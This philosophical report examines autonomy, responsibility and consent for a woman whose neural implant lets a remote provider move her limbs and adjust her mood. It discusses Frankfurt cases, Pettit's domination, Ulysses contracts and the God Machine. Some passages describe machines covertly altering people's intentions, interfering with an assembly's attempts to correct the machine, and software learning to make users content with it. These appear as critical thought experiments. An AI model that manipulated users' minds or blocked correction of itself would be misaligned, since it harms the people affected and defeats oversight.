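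Because a critic could reply that Jones might still have defied the threat, Frankfurt replaces it with a man named Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will make him decide and act as Black wishes, if necessary by manipulating his brain. But Jones chooses the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a machine programmed to do what Black does would work just as well in the example.

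Fischer's version, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), is even closer to the test case. Black, a neurosurgeon, secretly leaves a device in Jones's brain while removing a tumour. A computer uses the device to monitor how Jones is inclined to vote. If he leans towards the Democrat, the computer will make him decide to vote for the Republican. Jones votes Republican on his own, so the computer does not intervene.

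Some critics say that Jones had an alternative after all. They argue that he still has the general ability to vote for the Democrat, much as a driver stranded in the wilderness still knows how to drive. They add that he might not have voted Republican by his own choice, since he could have shown an inclination that set off the device. Frankfurt's defenders answer that neither is the kind of alternative that was supposed to make people responsible, because the stranded driver can't drive anywhere, and Jones no longer controls his vote once the device takes over.

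A more difficult objection concerns the early sign of what Jones will do, which the computer needs in order to time its intervention. If the sign determines his choice, anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If it doesn't, he could still have chosen otherwise after the sign appeared.

Pereboom answers with the example of Joe, who is inclined to cheat on his taxes. Joe won't change his mind unless a strong moral reason occurs to him, and nothing determines whether one will. If one did, a device would detect it and immediately make him cheat. No such reason occurs to him, so he cheats without the device intervening. Joe seems to have had no way to choose to pay, although nothing determined his choice. Critics dispute this example too.

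Much of the debate is about whether Jones really lacks alternatives, and many of Frankfurt's critics would agree that Black's unused device doesn't excuse Jones. The bioethicist John Harris goes further. On Pugh's (2017) reconstruction in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Harris holds that people are responsible only if their decisions make a robust difference to the world. The God Machine is an imagined device that changes people's minds only when they are about to do serious wrong. If such a machine would have secured the same result anyway, a person's decision doesn't make that robust difference. Harris's requirement seems too demanding, since a lifeguard who saves a swimmer deserves credit even if a colleague was about to dive in.

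In *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, Alvarez argues that the example fails because it requires a mechanism that could make Jones perform an action he can't avoid, which is inconsistent with what it is to act. If she is right, Black could at most make Jones's hand move, and that movement would not be Jones's action.

### Why Frankfurt's case does not settle the matter

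If Frankfurt's argument succeeds, it shows that Jones is responsible for his action, but not that he is free in every way that matters. Frankfurt himself writes of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him."

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, set out in *Republicanism* (1997), explains what is wrong with Jones's situation. Pettit describes a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master lets him. For Pettit, someone is unfree when another agent can interfere in her choices arbitrarily, without having to respect her interests or opinions. He calls this domination, and it exists even if the agent never uses the power. Jones is responsible for his vote, but Black still dominates him. The same would be true of the woman if the system could take over her arm whenever it chose, even if it never did.

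Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master is certain never to interfere, they see no reason to call the slave unfree in his daily choices. Pettit replies that a person who depends on someone else's goodwill lacks the status of a free person, however reliable the goodwill. Thomas Simpson also objects that almost any large group could overpower an individual if its members decided to, so domination could turn out to be everywhere. This objection is weaker for the linked system, because the provider already has the connection and the software, whereas a crowd would first have to organise itself.

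Some powers to interfere are harmless because the person subject to them can keep them in check. Fischer and Ravizza use the example of Sally, who is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right, but the instructor would have done so if she hadn't. Learners aren't usually under their instructors' domination, because the lesson lasts an hour, they can refuse to book another, and an instructor who abused the controls could lose his licence. The system in the test case has a similar power to intervene, but the link is permanent, so this power doesn't end as the instructor's does.

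Frankfurt's conclusion about responsibility also may not always carry over. In his example, Black plays no part in how Jones reaches his decision. Fischer's Jones doesn't even know that the device exists, but the woman knows about hers. If she stops considering choices that the provider might dislike, the system has influenced what she does without sending a signal. She may still be responsible, but she doesn't act exactly as she would have without it.

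### Five versions of one vote

To compare the accounts, suppose that the residents of the woman's street are voting by show of hands on whether to allow a clinic in the local park. The provider owns the clinic and wants it built. The system could be involved in her vote in five ways:

- **It stands by.** She favours the clinic and raises her hand. If she had been about to vote against it, the system would have made her vote in favour.
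- **It strengthens her intention.** She favours the clinic but is nervous about what her neighbours will think. The system stimulates her brain until the nervousness fades, and she raises her hand.
- **It blocks her intention.** She has decided to vote against. When the chair asks for votes against, her arm stays down.
- **It moves her limb.** She has decided to vote against, but her arm rises when the chair asks for votes in favour.
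- **It coordinates her with others.** It calms every linked resident who is nervously in favour, including her, and none who is nervously against. The clinic wins by three votes.

The test-case agreement covers only emergencies, so it permits none of these interventions. Consent aside, the table shows what each account counts as a loss. The last column assumes that she can't stop the system or hold anyone accountable for what it does.

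| Version | Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Reasons and ownership (Fischer and Ravizza) | History (Mele) | Relational (Mackenzie and Stoljar) | Non-domination (Pettit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands by | No loss | No loss | No loss | Loss if knowing about it makes her distrust her decisions | Loss |
| Strengthens | No loss if she wants to be less nervous | No loss if she can still respond to reasons against and has made the device her own | Probably no loss from one push; loss if many pushes have implanted her opinion | Gain or loss, depending on whether she trusts herself more or less | Loss |
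| Blocks | Motive intact; action lost | Reasoning intact; control of her arm lost | Values intact; action lost | Likely loss, because her neighbours never learn her view | Loss |
| Moves | Not her act | Not her act | Not her act | Likely loss, because her neighbours mistake the system's view for hers | Loss |
| Coordinates | As for strengthening | As for strengthening | As for strengthening | Likely loss, because residents can't rely on one another's votes | Loss for all linked residents |

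The accounts come closest to agreeing on the case where the system raises her arm, which doesn't count as her voting. They disagree most about the case where the system could have intervened but didn't. Frankfurt, Fischer and Ravizza, and Mele all look at how her vote came about, and the system had no part in that. Pettit looks at what the system could have done. These answers are compatible, since she can be the author of her vote while somebody else holds a veto over it.

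Blocking takes away freedom of action but not freedom of choice. Pugh illustrates the distinction with Alex, the violent young man in *A Clockwork Orange*, whose treatment makes him sick whenever he begins to form an intention to attack someone. He can still want to be violent but can't go through with it. A treatment that changed his emotions so that he never decided on violence would instead restrict his freedom of choice.

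Pugh adds that the two are hard to separate completely, because people make choices based on what they believe they can do. If the woman's arm stays down every time she tries to vote against the provider, she may eventually stop thinking of voting that way as an option. Repeated blocking can therefore cause a loss of autonomy in the stricter sense.

Whether strengthening is a loss depends on facts that an observer at the meeting couldn't see. Suppose she has always wished she were braver in public, and would have kept her hand down if a neighbour had pointed out that the clinic would block the only wheelchair path. Then she endorses the change and still responds to reasons. If the calm also stops her from responding to the neighbour's point, she fails Fischer and Ravizza's test, however much she likes feeling calm. Mele would also ask why she favours the clinic. If the system has spent a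 year making her feel slightly happier whenever someone mentions the provider, her opinion may be no more her own than Beth's love of philosophy.

Loss of autonomy through coordination is the easiest kind to overlook. The system decided the vote by choosing whose nerves to calm, but each linked resident did what he or she already wanted to do and could truthfully say so afterwards. The first three accounts apply to one person at a time, so they may reveal nothing wrong with any of the residents.

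### Whether the device is somebody else

So far, this report has treated the system as a separate agent that acts on the woman. Some philosophers think an implant could become part of her, or that it isn't an agent at all, and either view affects whether it can violate her rights.

Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, examine this question for devices that work entirely inside the skull. Their example is patient X, who agrees to an implant that treats depression by stimulating the circuits on which her antidepressants used to act, knowing it will adapt. After several months of learning, the device detects the start of a depressive episode and stimulates the brain's reward circuits instead. The episode passes, but she becomes euphoric and impulsive and finds it harder to control herself. Tesink and colleagues argue that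 her consent probably didn't cover this stimulation, which could therefore infringe her mental rights, such as a right to mental integrity.

Rights are normally claims against other moral agents. Lightning can set off an epileptic seizure without violating anybody's rights, and a person who upsets herself by recalling a painful memory hasn't violated her own. So if the device itself infringed patient X's rights, it must be a moral agent distinct from her.

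Philosophers disagree about whether it could be a moral agent. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders call any system an agent if it is autonomous, interactive and adaptive, and a moral agent if its actions have moral consequences. It needs no thoughts or feelings. Others require consciousness, which would probably exclude existing devices. Tesink and colleagues adopt the weaker standard for the sake of argument and consider three relationships between device and user:

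| Relationship | What happened to patient X | Did the device infringe her rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | Something else altered her mind | Yes, if she had not consented |
| One agent | One part of her affected another, as when a memory comes to mind unbidden | No |
| Hybrid | They act sometimes together and sometimes separately | Only if they were acting separately |

The one-agent view has some appeal because many unconscious processes in the brain already influence what people do. Walter Glannon argues that sharing control with a device is not fundamentally different from sharing it with these processes. But if integration removed every ground for complaint, then the more thoroughly a device shaped a woman's motives, the less it could wrong her. Anyone who thinks rights should protect the mind from takeover would expect the opposite.

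A linked system makes the one-agent view even less plausible. The electrodes in the woman's body might become part of her, as an artificial hip does, but the remote software serves many other people, and the provider can change it for its own reasons. When the provider sends an update that alters her mood, another agent has acted on her, even if through part of her body. Tesink and colleagues allow for this, since they say integration removes the rights problem only if no one else is infringing her rights.

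If the device isn't a moral agent, a human or an organisation must be responsible for any infringement. Tesink and colleagues doubt that the designer or the doctor is. The designer has less control over a learning algorithm as it takes in data, and the doctor neither chooses individual stimulations nor knows about them in advance. If the device can't be blamed either, nobody would be responsible for altering patient X's mind.

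That conclusion is hard to accept. Someone who releases a tiger in a school wrongs the child it attacks, even though he doesn't decide whom it bites. Similarly, a company that releases software because it will find new ways to stimulate the brain can be answerable for failing to limit what the software finds, even if the company didn't predict the particular result. So we can deny that the device is an agent and still hold that patient X's rights are intact, as long as we don't require the wrongdoer to control every detail.

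### Who is responsible when the system acts through someone

Tesink and colleagues leave a full treatment of responsibility for later work, but they stress that infringing a right is different from deserving blame for it. Whether a device infringes someone's rights also affects how we judge other people. A doctor who knows that a device is altering a patient without permission and leaves it on may be complicit. But complicity requires a primary wrongdoer, so if the device can't be one and nobody else is, the doctor is at most negligent.

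The question is more pressing when someone else is hurt. Suppose the woman's arm strikes a neighbour as they leave the meeting, and he falls and breaks his wrist. If the system moved her arm against her will, she did not hit him, any more than she would have if somebody had grabbed her arm and swung it. If she hit him in anger and the system did nothing, the act is entirely hers. If she saw him slip and tried to catch him, but the system held her arm still, she isn't to blame for the fall, though the provider may be.

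If the system strengthened her anger, we need to know how the added anger affected what she did, and Frankfurt's discussion of threats helps here. If she would have hit him anyway for reasons of her own, the added anger may excuse her no more than the threat excused the man who ignored it. If it overwhelmed all her other thoughts, she is more like the man who panicked. Frankfurt admits that it can be very hard to know which of these happened, even with an ordinary threat. With an implant, the person herself may not be able to tell.

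Her earlier choices also affect whether she is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tom, who becomes violent when drunk and can't help punching someone. We still blame him, because he chose to drink. If the woman knew that a certain setting made her aggressive and switched it on before the meeting, she shares the blame for what followed. Accepting the implant does not by itself make her share the blame, unless the provider had warned her of a serious risk that it would make her hurt people.

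Kamienski asks whether the soldier, the commander, the manufacturer or the AI would be accountable if a soldier's implant misread his brain and contributed to a wrongful act. He fears accountability may diffuse among them. This could easily happen in practice, but several people can share responsibility without any of them escaping it. In the test case, the provider writes the updates, sees the recordings and decides when the system may take control, so it probably bears most of the responsibility for harm the system does through her, even if no employee intended or foresaw the blow.

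### How a device can increase autonomy

The woman is paralysed when she receives the offer, so her present life is a fairer comparison than the one critics of linked systems tend to make, with an imaginary person who has full control of her body and mind. On several of the accounts above, the implant could leave her with more autonomy than she has now.

Bioethicists often take autonomy to include freedom of action as well as freedom of choice. Paralysis can leave a person able to make choices but unable to carry most of them out. If an implant lets her stand up, leave the house and visit a friend when she decides to, she regains much of what makes autonomy valuable. This may be true even if the movements feel strange. Tesink and colleagues point out that a device can increase a Parkinson's patient's capacity to act while reducing her sense of agency, because she doesn't identify with the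 device.

On Pettit's account, she may also gain from the implant. Carers who dress her, feed her and open the door have considerable power over her, even if they are kind. A carer who disapproves of her friends could be slow to drive her to see them. With the implant, she may no longer need him, so she would escape his power but come under the provider's. Which is worse depends on what each can do to her and whether she can replace them. She can dismiss a carer if she can find another, but not the provider once the link is permanent.

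The case for devices that improve self-control applies to interventions in people's motives. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants his craving to stop moving him. A device that suppressed the craving would bring his will into line with what he wants it to be, which is what Frankfurt means by a free will. The two women with binge eating disorder who felt more in control with their implants fit this description.

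Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, defends moral enhancement that changes emotions directly, without improving a person's reasoning or beliefs. Harris thinks such enhancement always takes away too much freedom. Douglas imagines a judge, James, who grew up in a racist environment and knows that his emotional reactions still make him harsher towards African-American defendants. If James takes a drug that reduces this bias, he acts more in line with his own considered values, although the drug has not given him a new argument.

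People already use drug-free methods that bypass reasoning. Douglas describes a man who keeps cheating on his partners and tells his friends he will no longer go to a certain bar, so that he would be embarrassed if they saw him there. He controls himself by avoiding temptation, without correcting any false belief. Therapists treat fear of spiders by gradually exposing patients to more spider-like things, and this can work even if patients still believe spiders are dangerous. If these methods are acceptable, bypassing a person's reasoning can't be objectionable in itself.

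Mele could accept most of this. James knows about his bias, decides to take the drug for his own reasons and can reconsider later. He is therefore using his capacity to control his mental life, whereas the brainwashers bypassed Beth's. But the argument supports only changes the person has chosen. If the provider decided that the woman was too timid and made her bolder without telling her, the change wouldn't be an act of self-control on her part, even if she later enjoyed being bold.

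Tesink and colleagues discuss a relational view of neurotechnology defended by Sara Goering and colleagues. People often need others to understand their intentions and help carry them out. On this view, an implant can provide similar support, and the woman can need it and still govern herself, just as a diplomat who needs an interpreter can.

A psychiatrist quoted by Kamienski compares such implants to an electric bicycle that adds power when it senses the rider is struggling. Kamienski replies that the user of an implant is not fully aware of when and how it acts. A cyclist, by contrast, can feel the motor and still chooses where to go.

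People can also rely too much on help they can see. Kamienski cites a study by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which participants followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80 per cent of the time. They were using ordinary AI rather than implants, so we can't infer from the figure how often the woman would accept a mistaken push. But the study suggests that being free to reject the system's help would not be enough to keep her decisions her own.

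The woman gains autonomy from an implant that carries out her intentions and, if she wants, helps her resist impulses she would rather not act on. The provider doesn't need permanent power over her limbs for her to have these benefits. If engineers can build an implant that runs inside her body and changes only when she agrees, she won't have to replace a carer she could dismiss with a provider she is unable to dismiss.

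## Binding oneself in advance and withdrawing later

People sometimes want to be unable to dismiss whoever restrains them. A gambler may ask a casino to turn him away next month however much he pleads, and he may govern his life better as a result. This is precommitment, a choice made now to restrict one's later choices. If the woman in the test case accepts the system's emergency control of her limbs for a similar reason, the provider can argue that this power over her expresses her autonomy. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson have made this argument about a much more powerful machine.

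### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson (2012) set their thought experiment in 2050 in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*. By then, scientists can alter the genes of human embryos so that outside equipment can measure and control individual neurons. A worldwide network collects the neurons' signals for a self-teaching computer called the God Machine. The machine monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds without anybody noticing.

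The machine ignores minor lies and infidelities. But if a man intends to kill an innocent person and is certain to go through with it, the machine changes his intention. He takes this for an ordinary change of mind and attributes his sudden aversion to killing to a good moral education. People know that the machine exists and suspect that it intervenes, but nobody knows how often. It rarely does, because biomedical treatment and other methods have made nearly everyone more altruistic and fair. Some people who prize complete freedom take extra courses and therapy to get rid of their remaining bad intentions, so that the machine never has a reason to intervene.

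People in the story disagree about whether the machine should also prevent adultery or cheating in exams. The machine itself decides to prevent only acts that would lead to imprisonment, and the prisons then close.

Savulescu and Persson don't count the machine as moral enhancement, because it stops people from doing wrong without making them better. They accept that the machine can undermine autonomy, which they define as the ability to make informed, rational decisions and act on them. But they think it need not do so when people connect to it voluntarily, because connecting is then a precommitment like that of Ulysses.

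Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He stopped his crew's ears with wax, had them tie him to the mast, and told them to tie him more tightly if he begged for release. When he begged, they tightened the ropes, and the ship passed safely. Savulescu and Persson point out that his plea may have expressed the only desire he felt at that moment. But that desire was irrational, and he had given the order after thinking clearly about what would be best for him, so the crew respected his autonomy by ignoring his plea.

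Nobody in the story of 2050 is in quite this position, because the machine works through neurons that scientists altered before birth. The argument depends on a variant in which someone asks to be connected, such as a man with a violent temper who goes to a clinic. Savulescu and Persson don't want to limit connection to volunteers. They see little wrong with connecting children, who could decide as adults whether to stay connected. They also admit that criminals are unlikely to volunteer, so ending crime would mean connecting some people against their will.

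They defend this by arguing that any lost freedom would be "outweighed by the fact that there are no victims suffering from serious crimes", as quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate. In the same review, David DeGrazia warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, while Bronstein doubts that moral perfection is worth losing so much autonomy.

Protecting potential victims is a separate defence from the appeal to Ulysses. It applies to everyone, whether or not they volunteered, while the appeal to Ulysses applies only to volunteers, who are probably the people least likely to commit murder. A provider can't use one defence to make up for weaknesses in the other. If the system may seize the woman's arm because she might otherwise hurt someone, the provider needs to show that she is dangerous and can't rely on her signature.

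### Freedom to fall

John Harris objected to this kind of project before the God Machine appeared. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) starts from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that people can't choose the good unless they are free to choose otherwise, and that there is no virtue in doing what one must. He wants people to avoid wrongdoing because they have moral, legal and prudential reasons to, rather than because somebody has made it impossible.

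Pugh objects that Harris is inconsistent about why this freedom matters, since Harris says both that autonomy requires it and that virtue does. A volunteer can give up the chance to show one virtue, self-control, without giving up his autonomy. Ulysses showed no self-control at the mast, because the ropes held him, but he was carrying out his own plan. Similarly, a man who gives a friend his car keys before a party gets no credit for not driving, yet nobody thinks the friend has taken away his autonomy. Harris's point about virtue is therefore a weak objection to self-binding, though it may be a good objection to binding everybody else.

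*Objections to the God machine thought experiment* raises a different problem. It questions whether a machine that does only what Savulescu and Persson describe is intelligible, given how philosophers usually relate beliefs, desires and intentions to action. Suppose a man intends to kill his brother because he hates him and believes that the brother has ruined him. If the machine deletes only the intention, he will presumably form it again a minute later. If it also deletes the hatred and the belief, it has changed a large part of his life, and he may no longer understand why he moved to another city to get away from his brother. The ropes, by contrast, restrained Ulysses's body without changing his desire to go to the Sirens.

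The would-be killer is also wrong in an important way when he credits his education for his change of heart. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, argues that moral education differs from biological manipulation even when both have the same effect on the brain. A teacher has to be able to justify what she teaches with reasons that the pupil should accept, and the pupil may answer back and change the teacher's mind. The God Machine changes the man's mind without giving him any reason he could dispute.

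### Testing the comparison with Ulysses

Sparrow nevertheless accepts that people may bind themselves. At worst, he writes, this is "the tyranny of an earlier self over a later self", and people have a right to it within limits. He adds that Ulysses could have done without ropes by getting too drunk to reach the helm. Sparrow objects to the power that some people would hold over others, which is domination in Pettit's sense.

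Whether the volunteer is like Ulysses depends on the terms. Ulysses decided what the restraint would do, and the ropes that held him to the mast couldn't also change his opinion of his crew. He decided that it would end once the ship had passed the island. He also chose who held the rope. The crew would have died too if he had steered for the rocks, so their interests matched his, and the wax in their ears kept them from hearing the song or his pleas. The bargain would have been different if a merchant in the last port had offered to tie him up for free, on condition that the merchant kept the end of the rope and decided what counted as a Siren.

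Ulysses also knew that he was tied up, and could judge afterwards whether his plan had worked. Someone connected to the God Machine never learns when it has acted, so they can't find out whether it is acting as agreed.

Psychiatry has a more ordinary version of the same idea. In a Ulysses contract, also called a self-binding directive, someone with bipolar disorder writes while he is well that doctors should treat him in a future manic episode even if he then refuses. Mania can feel wonderful even while it leads a person to give away his savings. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed 565 written answers from people in the UK who reported having the condition. Of the respondents, 82 per cent supported such directives, most of them because illness distorted their thinking. The respondents chose to take part,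 so the figure may not hold for all patients, but it shows that some do want to bind themselves in advance.

The table compares these arrangements with the test case. It assumes a carefully written directive and a God Machine for volunteers only.

| | Ulysses | Psychiatric directive | God Machine | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the restraint does | Holds him to the mast | Provides treatment he has described | Changes his intentions | Moves or stops her limbs |
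| What triggers it | The Sirens' song | Signs of illness he has listed | Acts the machine classes as grave | Whatever the software classes as an emergency |
| When it ends | After the island | When he has recovered | No end stated | Never |
| Who is in control | His crew | Doctors subject to the law | The machine | The provider |
| Whether the person knows | Yes | Yes | No | Usually, if a limb moves |

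In the test case, the provider can act on the woman's body for as long as she lives, under software it can rewrite. That power needs an end date, or at least a way out. People can validly consent to permanent changes. A man can have a vasectomy, for example, knowing that surgeons may be unable to reverse it, but the operation gives the surgeon no continuing power over him.

Emergency control could still be a genuine precommitment if the woman, like Ulysses, specified the act, its trigger and its duration in advance. For example, she might ask the system to stiffen her legs for up to ten seconds whenever she starts to fall, and to tell her each time it has done so. The provider would still have control, but it would have much less to decide.

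### Selling oneself

In *How to be Good*, Harris compares joining the God Machine to selling or giving oneself into slavery. The classic argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill says we should leave a person's voluntary acts alone out of respect for his liberty. A man who sells himself as a slave gives up all future use of that liberty in a single act, which defeats the reason for leaving him alone. The principle of freedom therefore can't require that he be "free not to be free", and Mill concludes that the contract should be void.

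Mill gave a further, more widely applicable reason in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He thought people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but not when they try to decide irrevocably now what will be best for them in the distant future. Their judgment deserves trust when it rests on personal experience, and much less when they form it before having the experience and can't revise it afterwards. The woman's agreement to a permanent link fits this description fairly closely, since she can't know what living with the link is like until she has it.

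Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply that Harris exaggerates. The God Machine prevents acts such as murder, torture and rape but leaves people free to do everything else, including cheating on their taxes. They compare joining it to entering a social contract that imposes laws, which limit what citizens of a decent state may do without making them slaves. They concede that the machine goes further than law, because people can break a law and accept the punishment, while the machine removes the ability to commit the acts it prohibits. They think the horror of those acts justifies this.

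The reply seems right about daily life under the machine, since someone who can do anything but commit atrocities does not live like a slave. But in the original story the machine itself chose which acts to forbid, so the volunteer has agreed to any limits it sets later as well as the current ones. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, argues that a machine capable of doing this job would have to think for itself, and might convince itself that new interventions were justified. In his deliberately grotesque example, it concludes that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineers all future children to have neither. Mill's argument has little force against giving up a few fixed options, but considerable force against letting somebody else decide how many to give up.

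The machine in the original story also blocks a wider range of acts than the reply suggests. It blocks acts that lead to prison, and which acts those are depends on the law at the time. In the United States in the 1850s, federal law allowed courts to imprison people who hid escaped slaves, so the machine would have stopped people from hiding them. Persson and Savulescu could answer that the machine should follow real morality rather than the law, but the proposal then depends on whether the machine's moral judgment is correct and who can correct it.

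### Who may correct the machine

Harris asked how anybody would regulate, challenge or even review the machine's operations, as people can with power in a liberal democracy. Persson and Savulescu admit that their original article didn't deal with this. They now suggest that a democratically elected assembly could review the machine regularly and decide borderline cases. If people began to commit a permitted act very often, they argue, the case for preventing it would grow stronger.

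Some acts, however, would be on a blacklist for ever, such as killing or torturing innocent people without their consent. Others would be on a permanent white list. If members of the assembly were about to move an act off either list, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu accept that this limits democracy, but they remark that democracy is fallible and that Germany elected Hitler in 1933. (In fact the president appointed him chancellor, although his party had won the most seats.)

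Democracies sometimes make rules that a majority cannot change. Germany's post-war constitution forbids amendments that would abolish the protection of human dignity. A politician there can still propose such an amendment, argue for it and vote for it, and a court can then publicly strike it down and give its reasons. The God Machine would act earlier and in secret, by altering the politician's decision.

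This matters most when a permanent rule contains a mistake. Suppose the blacklist's wording counts switching off a ventilator after brain death as killing an innocent person. Doctors complain, and the assembly meets to correct it. Just before voting for the correction, each member changes her mind and believes her colleagues' speeches persuaded her. The rule survives, but if the machine can change the members' minds, nobody can tell whether the rule survived because it was sound, and their review of the machine means little.

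Persson and Savulescu also ask why people who are comfortable with an all-knowing God should find the machine disturbing. The Christian God would also know everybody's thoughts, and hardly anyone accuses him of violating privacy. But believers take God to be perfectly good, and they don't think engineers can alter him as they could the machine. Persson and Savulescu anticipate the worry that the machine could malfunction, and they answer that a God who permits the torture of children might not be reliable either, which may trouble a believer but doesn't give anyone a reason to trust the machine.

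Savulescu and Persson think humanity can't cope with its existing technologies unless people become more moral. Sparrow makes the practical objection that, if so, it is hard to see why these same people and their institutions would make good use of a machine for controlling minds. An authoritarian government would find it easier to make its citizens docile than to make them good.

### A way out that nobody has used

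An example about a locked room connects the dispute to withdrawal. In a variation on Frankfurt's cases, Persson and Savulescu argue that someone who wants to stay in a room and doesn't know the door is locked stays there freely. Harris replies with the example of a man whose government has secretly cancelled his passport. The man is proud of his passport and takes comfort in it even when he has no plans to travel. Harris thinks it would be odd to say the government has done him no harm as long as he never goes to an airport. He also imagines seriously ill people who keep painkillers so that they could end their lives if they had to. A machine secretly replaces the pills with sugar, and the patients die naturally without finding out.

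Both sides can be right, because the man in the room stays freely but still lacks something valuable. If the provider disables the switch meant to disconnect the woman in the test case, and doesn't tell her, she loses her way out that day. Her years of contented use may show that she wanted to stay, but they don't show that she could have left.

But precommitment only works if leaving is difficult. If Ulysses could have untied himself, the ropes would have been pointless. This problem is acute for Savulescu and Persson's God Machine, because people who grew up connected to it can disconnect as adults. An adult who wanted to murder someone would have an obvious reason to disconnect first. The machine would then either let him disconnect and lose its ability to prevent the murder, or change his mind about disconnecting too.

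The conflict is easier to manage when the danger is temporary. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme lets people shut themselves out of online gambling for six months, a year or five years, and they can't cancel during that time. The woman could similarly agree that the system may ignore an order to let go of her legs while she is falling downstairs but must obey it when she is sitting in a chair. If she also wants protection against sudden impulses, she could choose a two-day delay between asking to disconnect and being disconnected. That would restrain her for two days rather than for life, as the provider's "permanent" does.

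If consent is a waiver, the woman can also withdraw the system's permission to move her arm even though she agreed to a permanent link. English courts already treat contracts for personal service similarly. They may award damages against a singer who breaks a contract, but they won't order her to sing. At most, the woman might owe the provider money for an expensive implant.

### Approval after the system has changed her

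Suppose the woman has lived with the link for five years, during which the system has also been adjusting her mood. When a doctor asks whether she wants to keep the link, she says she has never been happier. Her answer can't authorise what the provider has already done. It might count as new consent to continue, but it is unclear how much weight to give it.

An answer is informative only if it would probably have been different had things been different. The strength of her approval as evidence is the ratio

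P(she approves | the link is good for her) / P(she approves | the link is bad for her)

If people approve in 90 per cent of good cases and 30 per cent of bad ones, her approval triples the odds that the link is good for her. If the system makes almost everyone approve in both cases, her approval barely changes those odds, even if she is completely sincere. The same applies to whether she is freely choosing to stay. If she would have said yes regardless of her own values and reasons, her yes is poor evidence that she used them.

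Software that adjusts stimulation to keep patients satisfied, and measures satisfaction by asking them, could learn to make them content with the implant as well as relieve their symptoms. This could happen without the system or anyone at the company intending it.

People can also come to accept a situation without any interference in their brains. Jon Elster discusses this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Such a preference is called adaptive because it has adjusted to what is available. Elster distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, which can be sensible. If the link is permanent, the woman may stop wishing to leave because wishing is painful and achieves nothing. A researcher who then finds that few users want to disconnect may be measuring an effect of the link's permanence.

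But suspicion about adaptive preferences can easily become contempt. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised people for using the idea to dismiss disabled people who say their lives are good. Before the operation, the woman may have told her doctors that she was content in her wheelchair. If they put this down to adaptation but take her happiness with the implant at face value, they are believing only the report that suits them.

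Doctors also normally trust cured patients who approve of their treatment, even when the cure has changed their attitudes. When someone recovers from severe depression on medication and says she is glad of the treatment, the medication has influenced her judgment. Ignoring her for that reason would be perverse, because then only her depressed self could judge the treatment. For similar reasons, the two women with implants for binge eating deserve to be believed when they say they feel more in control.

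Their approval is stronger evidence than that of the woman with the adjusted mood. An antidepressant acts on mood in general, and nobody can adjust it remotely whenever the patient starts to criticise its maker. The patient's family can see whether she has gone back to work. She can usually reduce the dose, in consultation with her doctor, and check whether she still thinks well of the drug. A drug that made people cheerful about everything would weaken even this kind of evidence, since they would be cheerful about the drug too.

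The obvious test for the woman is to switch off the mood adjustment for a while and ask her again. This is useful but not decisive, because stopping stimulation can itself cause distress, and Martin's plea to rejoin Caster's network shows how badly somebody may want a connection at the moment of losing it. Neither answer automatically represents her real view. If she gives the same answer in both states for similar reasons, however, there is little reason left to doubt it.

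She could also use precommitment to protect her later judgment. Before the operation, she might write down what would count as the link going wrong, such as losing interest in her sister or no longer arguing about politics, and give the list to a friend. If these things happen, the friend can ask for the mood adjustment to stop while they talk, an arrangement that binds the provider rather than the woman.

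### When the device speaks for the patient

The evidence is even harder to interpret if the system also produces the answer. A person who can't speak or move may be able to say yes or no only through an implant that decodes her brain activity. If the doctor asks whether she wants to keep the implant, her reply also has to come through the implant.

In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) offers a speculative model of consent for people connected to machines. The model assumes that the user's own brain must carry out any processing that directly determines whether consent is valid. If an external machine did all of it, nobody would have consented. If brain and machine share the work, the amount of consent-related processing is I = g(Φ, F), where Φ is the brain's capacity, F is the information passing between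 brain and machine, and g rises with both. Since the brain has to handle this flow, F can't exceed Φ, so I can't exceed g(Φ, Φ), however powerful the machine is.

The starting assumption is plausible, but it concerns making a decision rather than expressing one. A patient who spells out a refusal by blinking at a letter board has made the decision in her own brain, and the board only helps her express it. A decoder can also help express a decision without making it. Kitamura also assumes that brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, would remove the ceiling because they are not machines. But the tissue's being biological would be no reassurance if a company could control it, because the important thing is who can influence the result.

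A decoder's failures can be harder to notice than a letter board's. *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) reported that four people with ALS who had lost all movement could answer yes-or-no questions, with about 70 per cent accuracy, through a device that measured blood oxygen in the brain. Its claim that the patients seemed content with life received wide attention. *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper in 2019 over problems with the data and analysis. The patients had no other way to communicate, so they could not confirm or correct the results.

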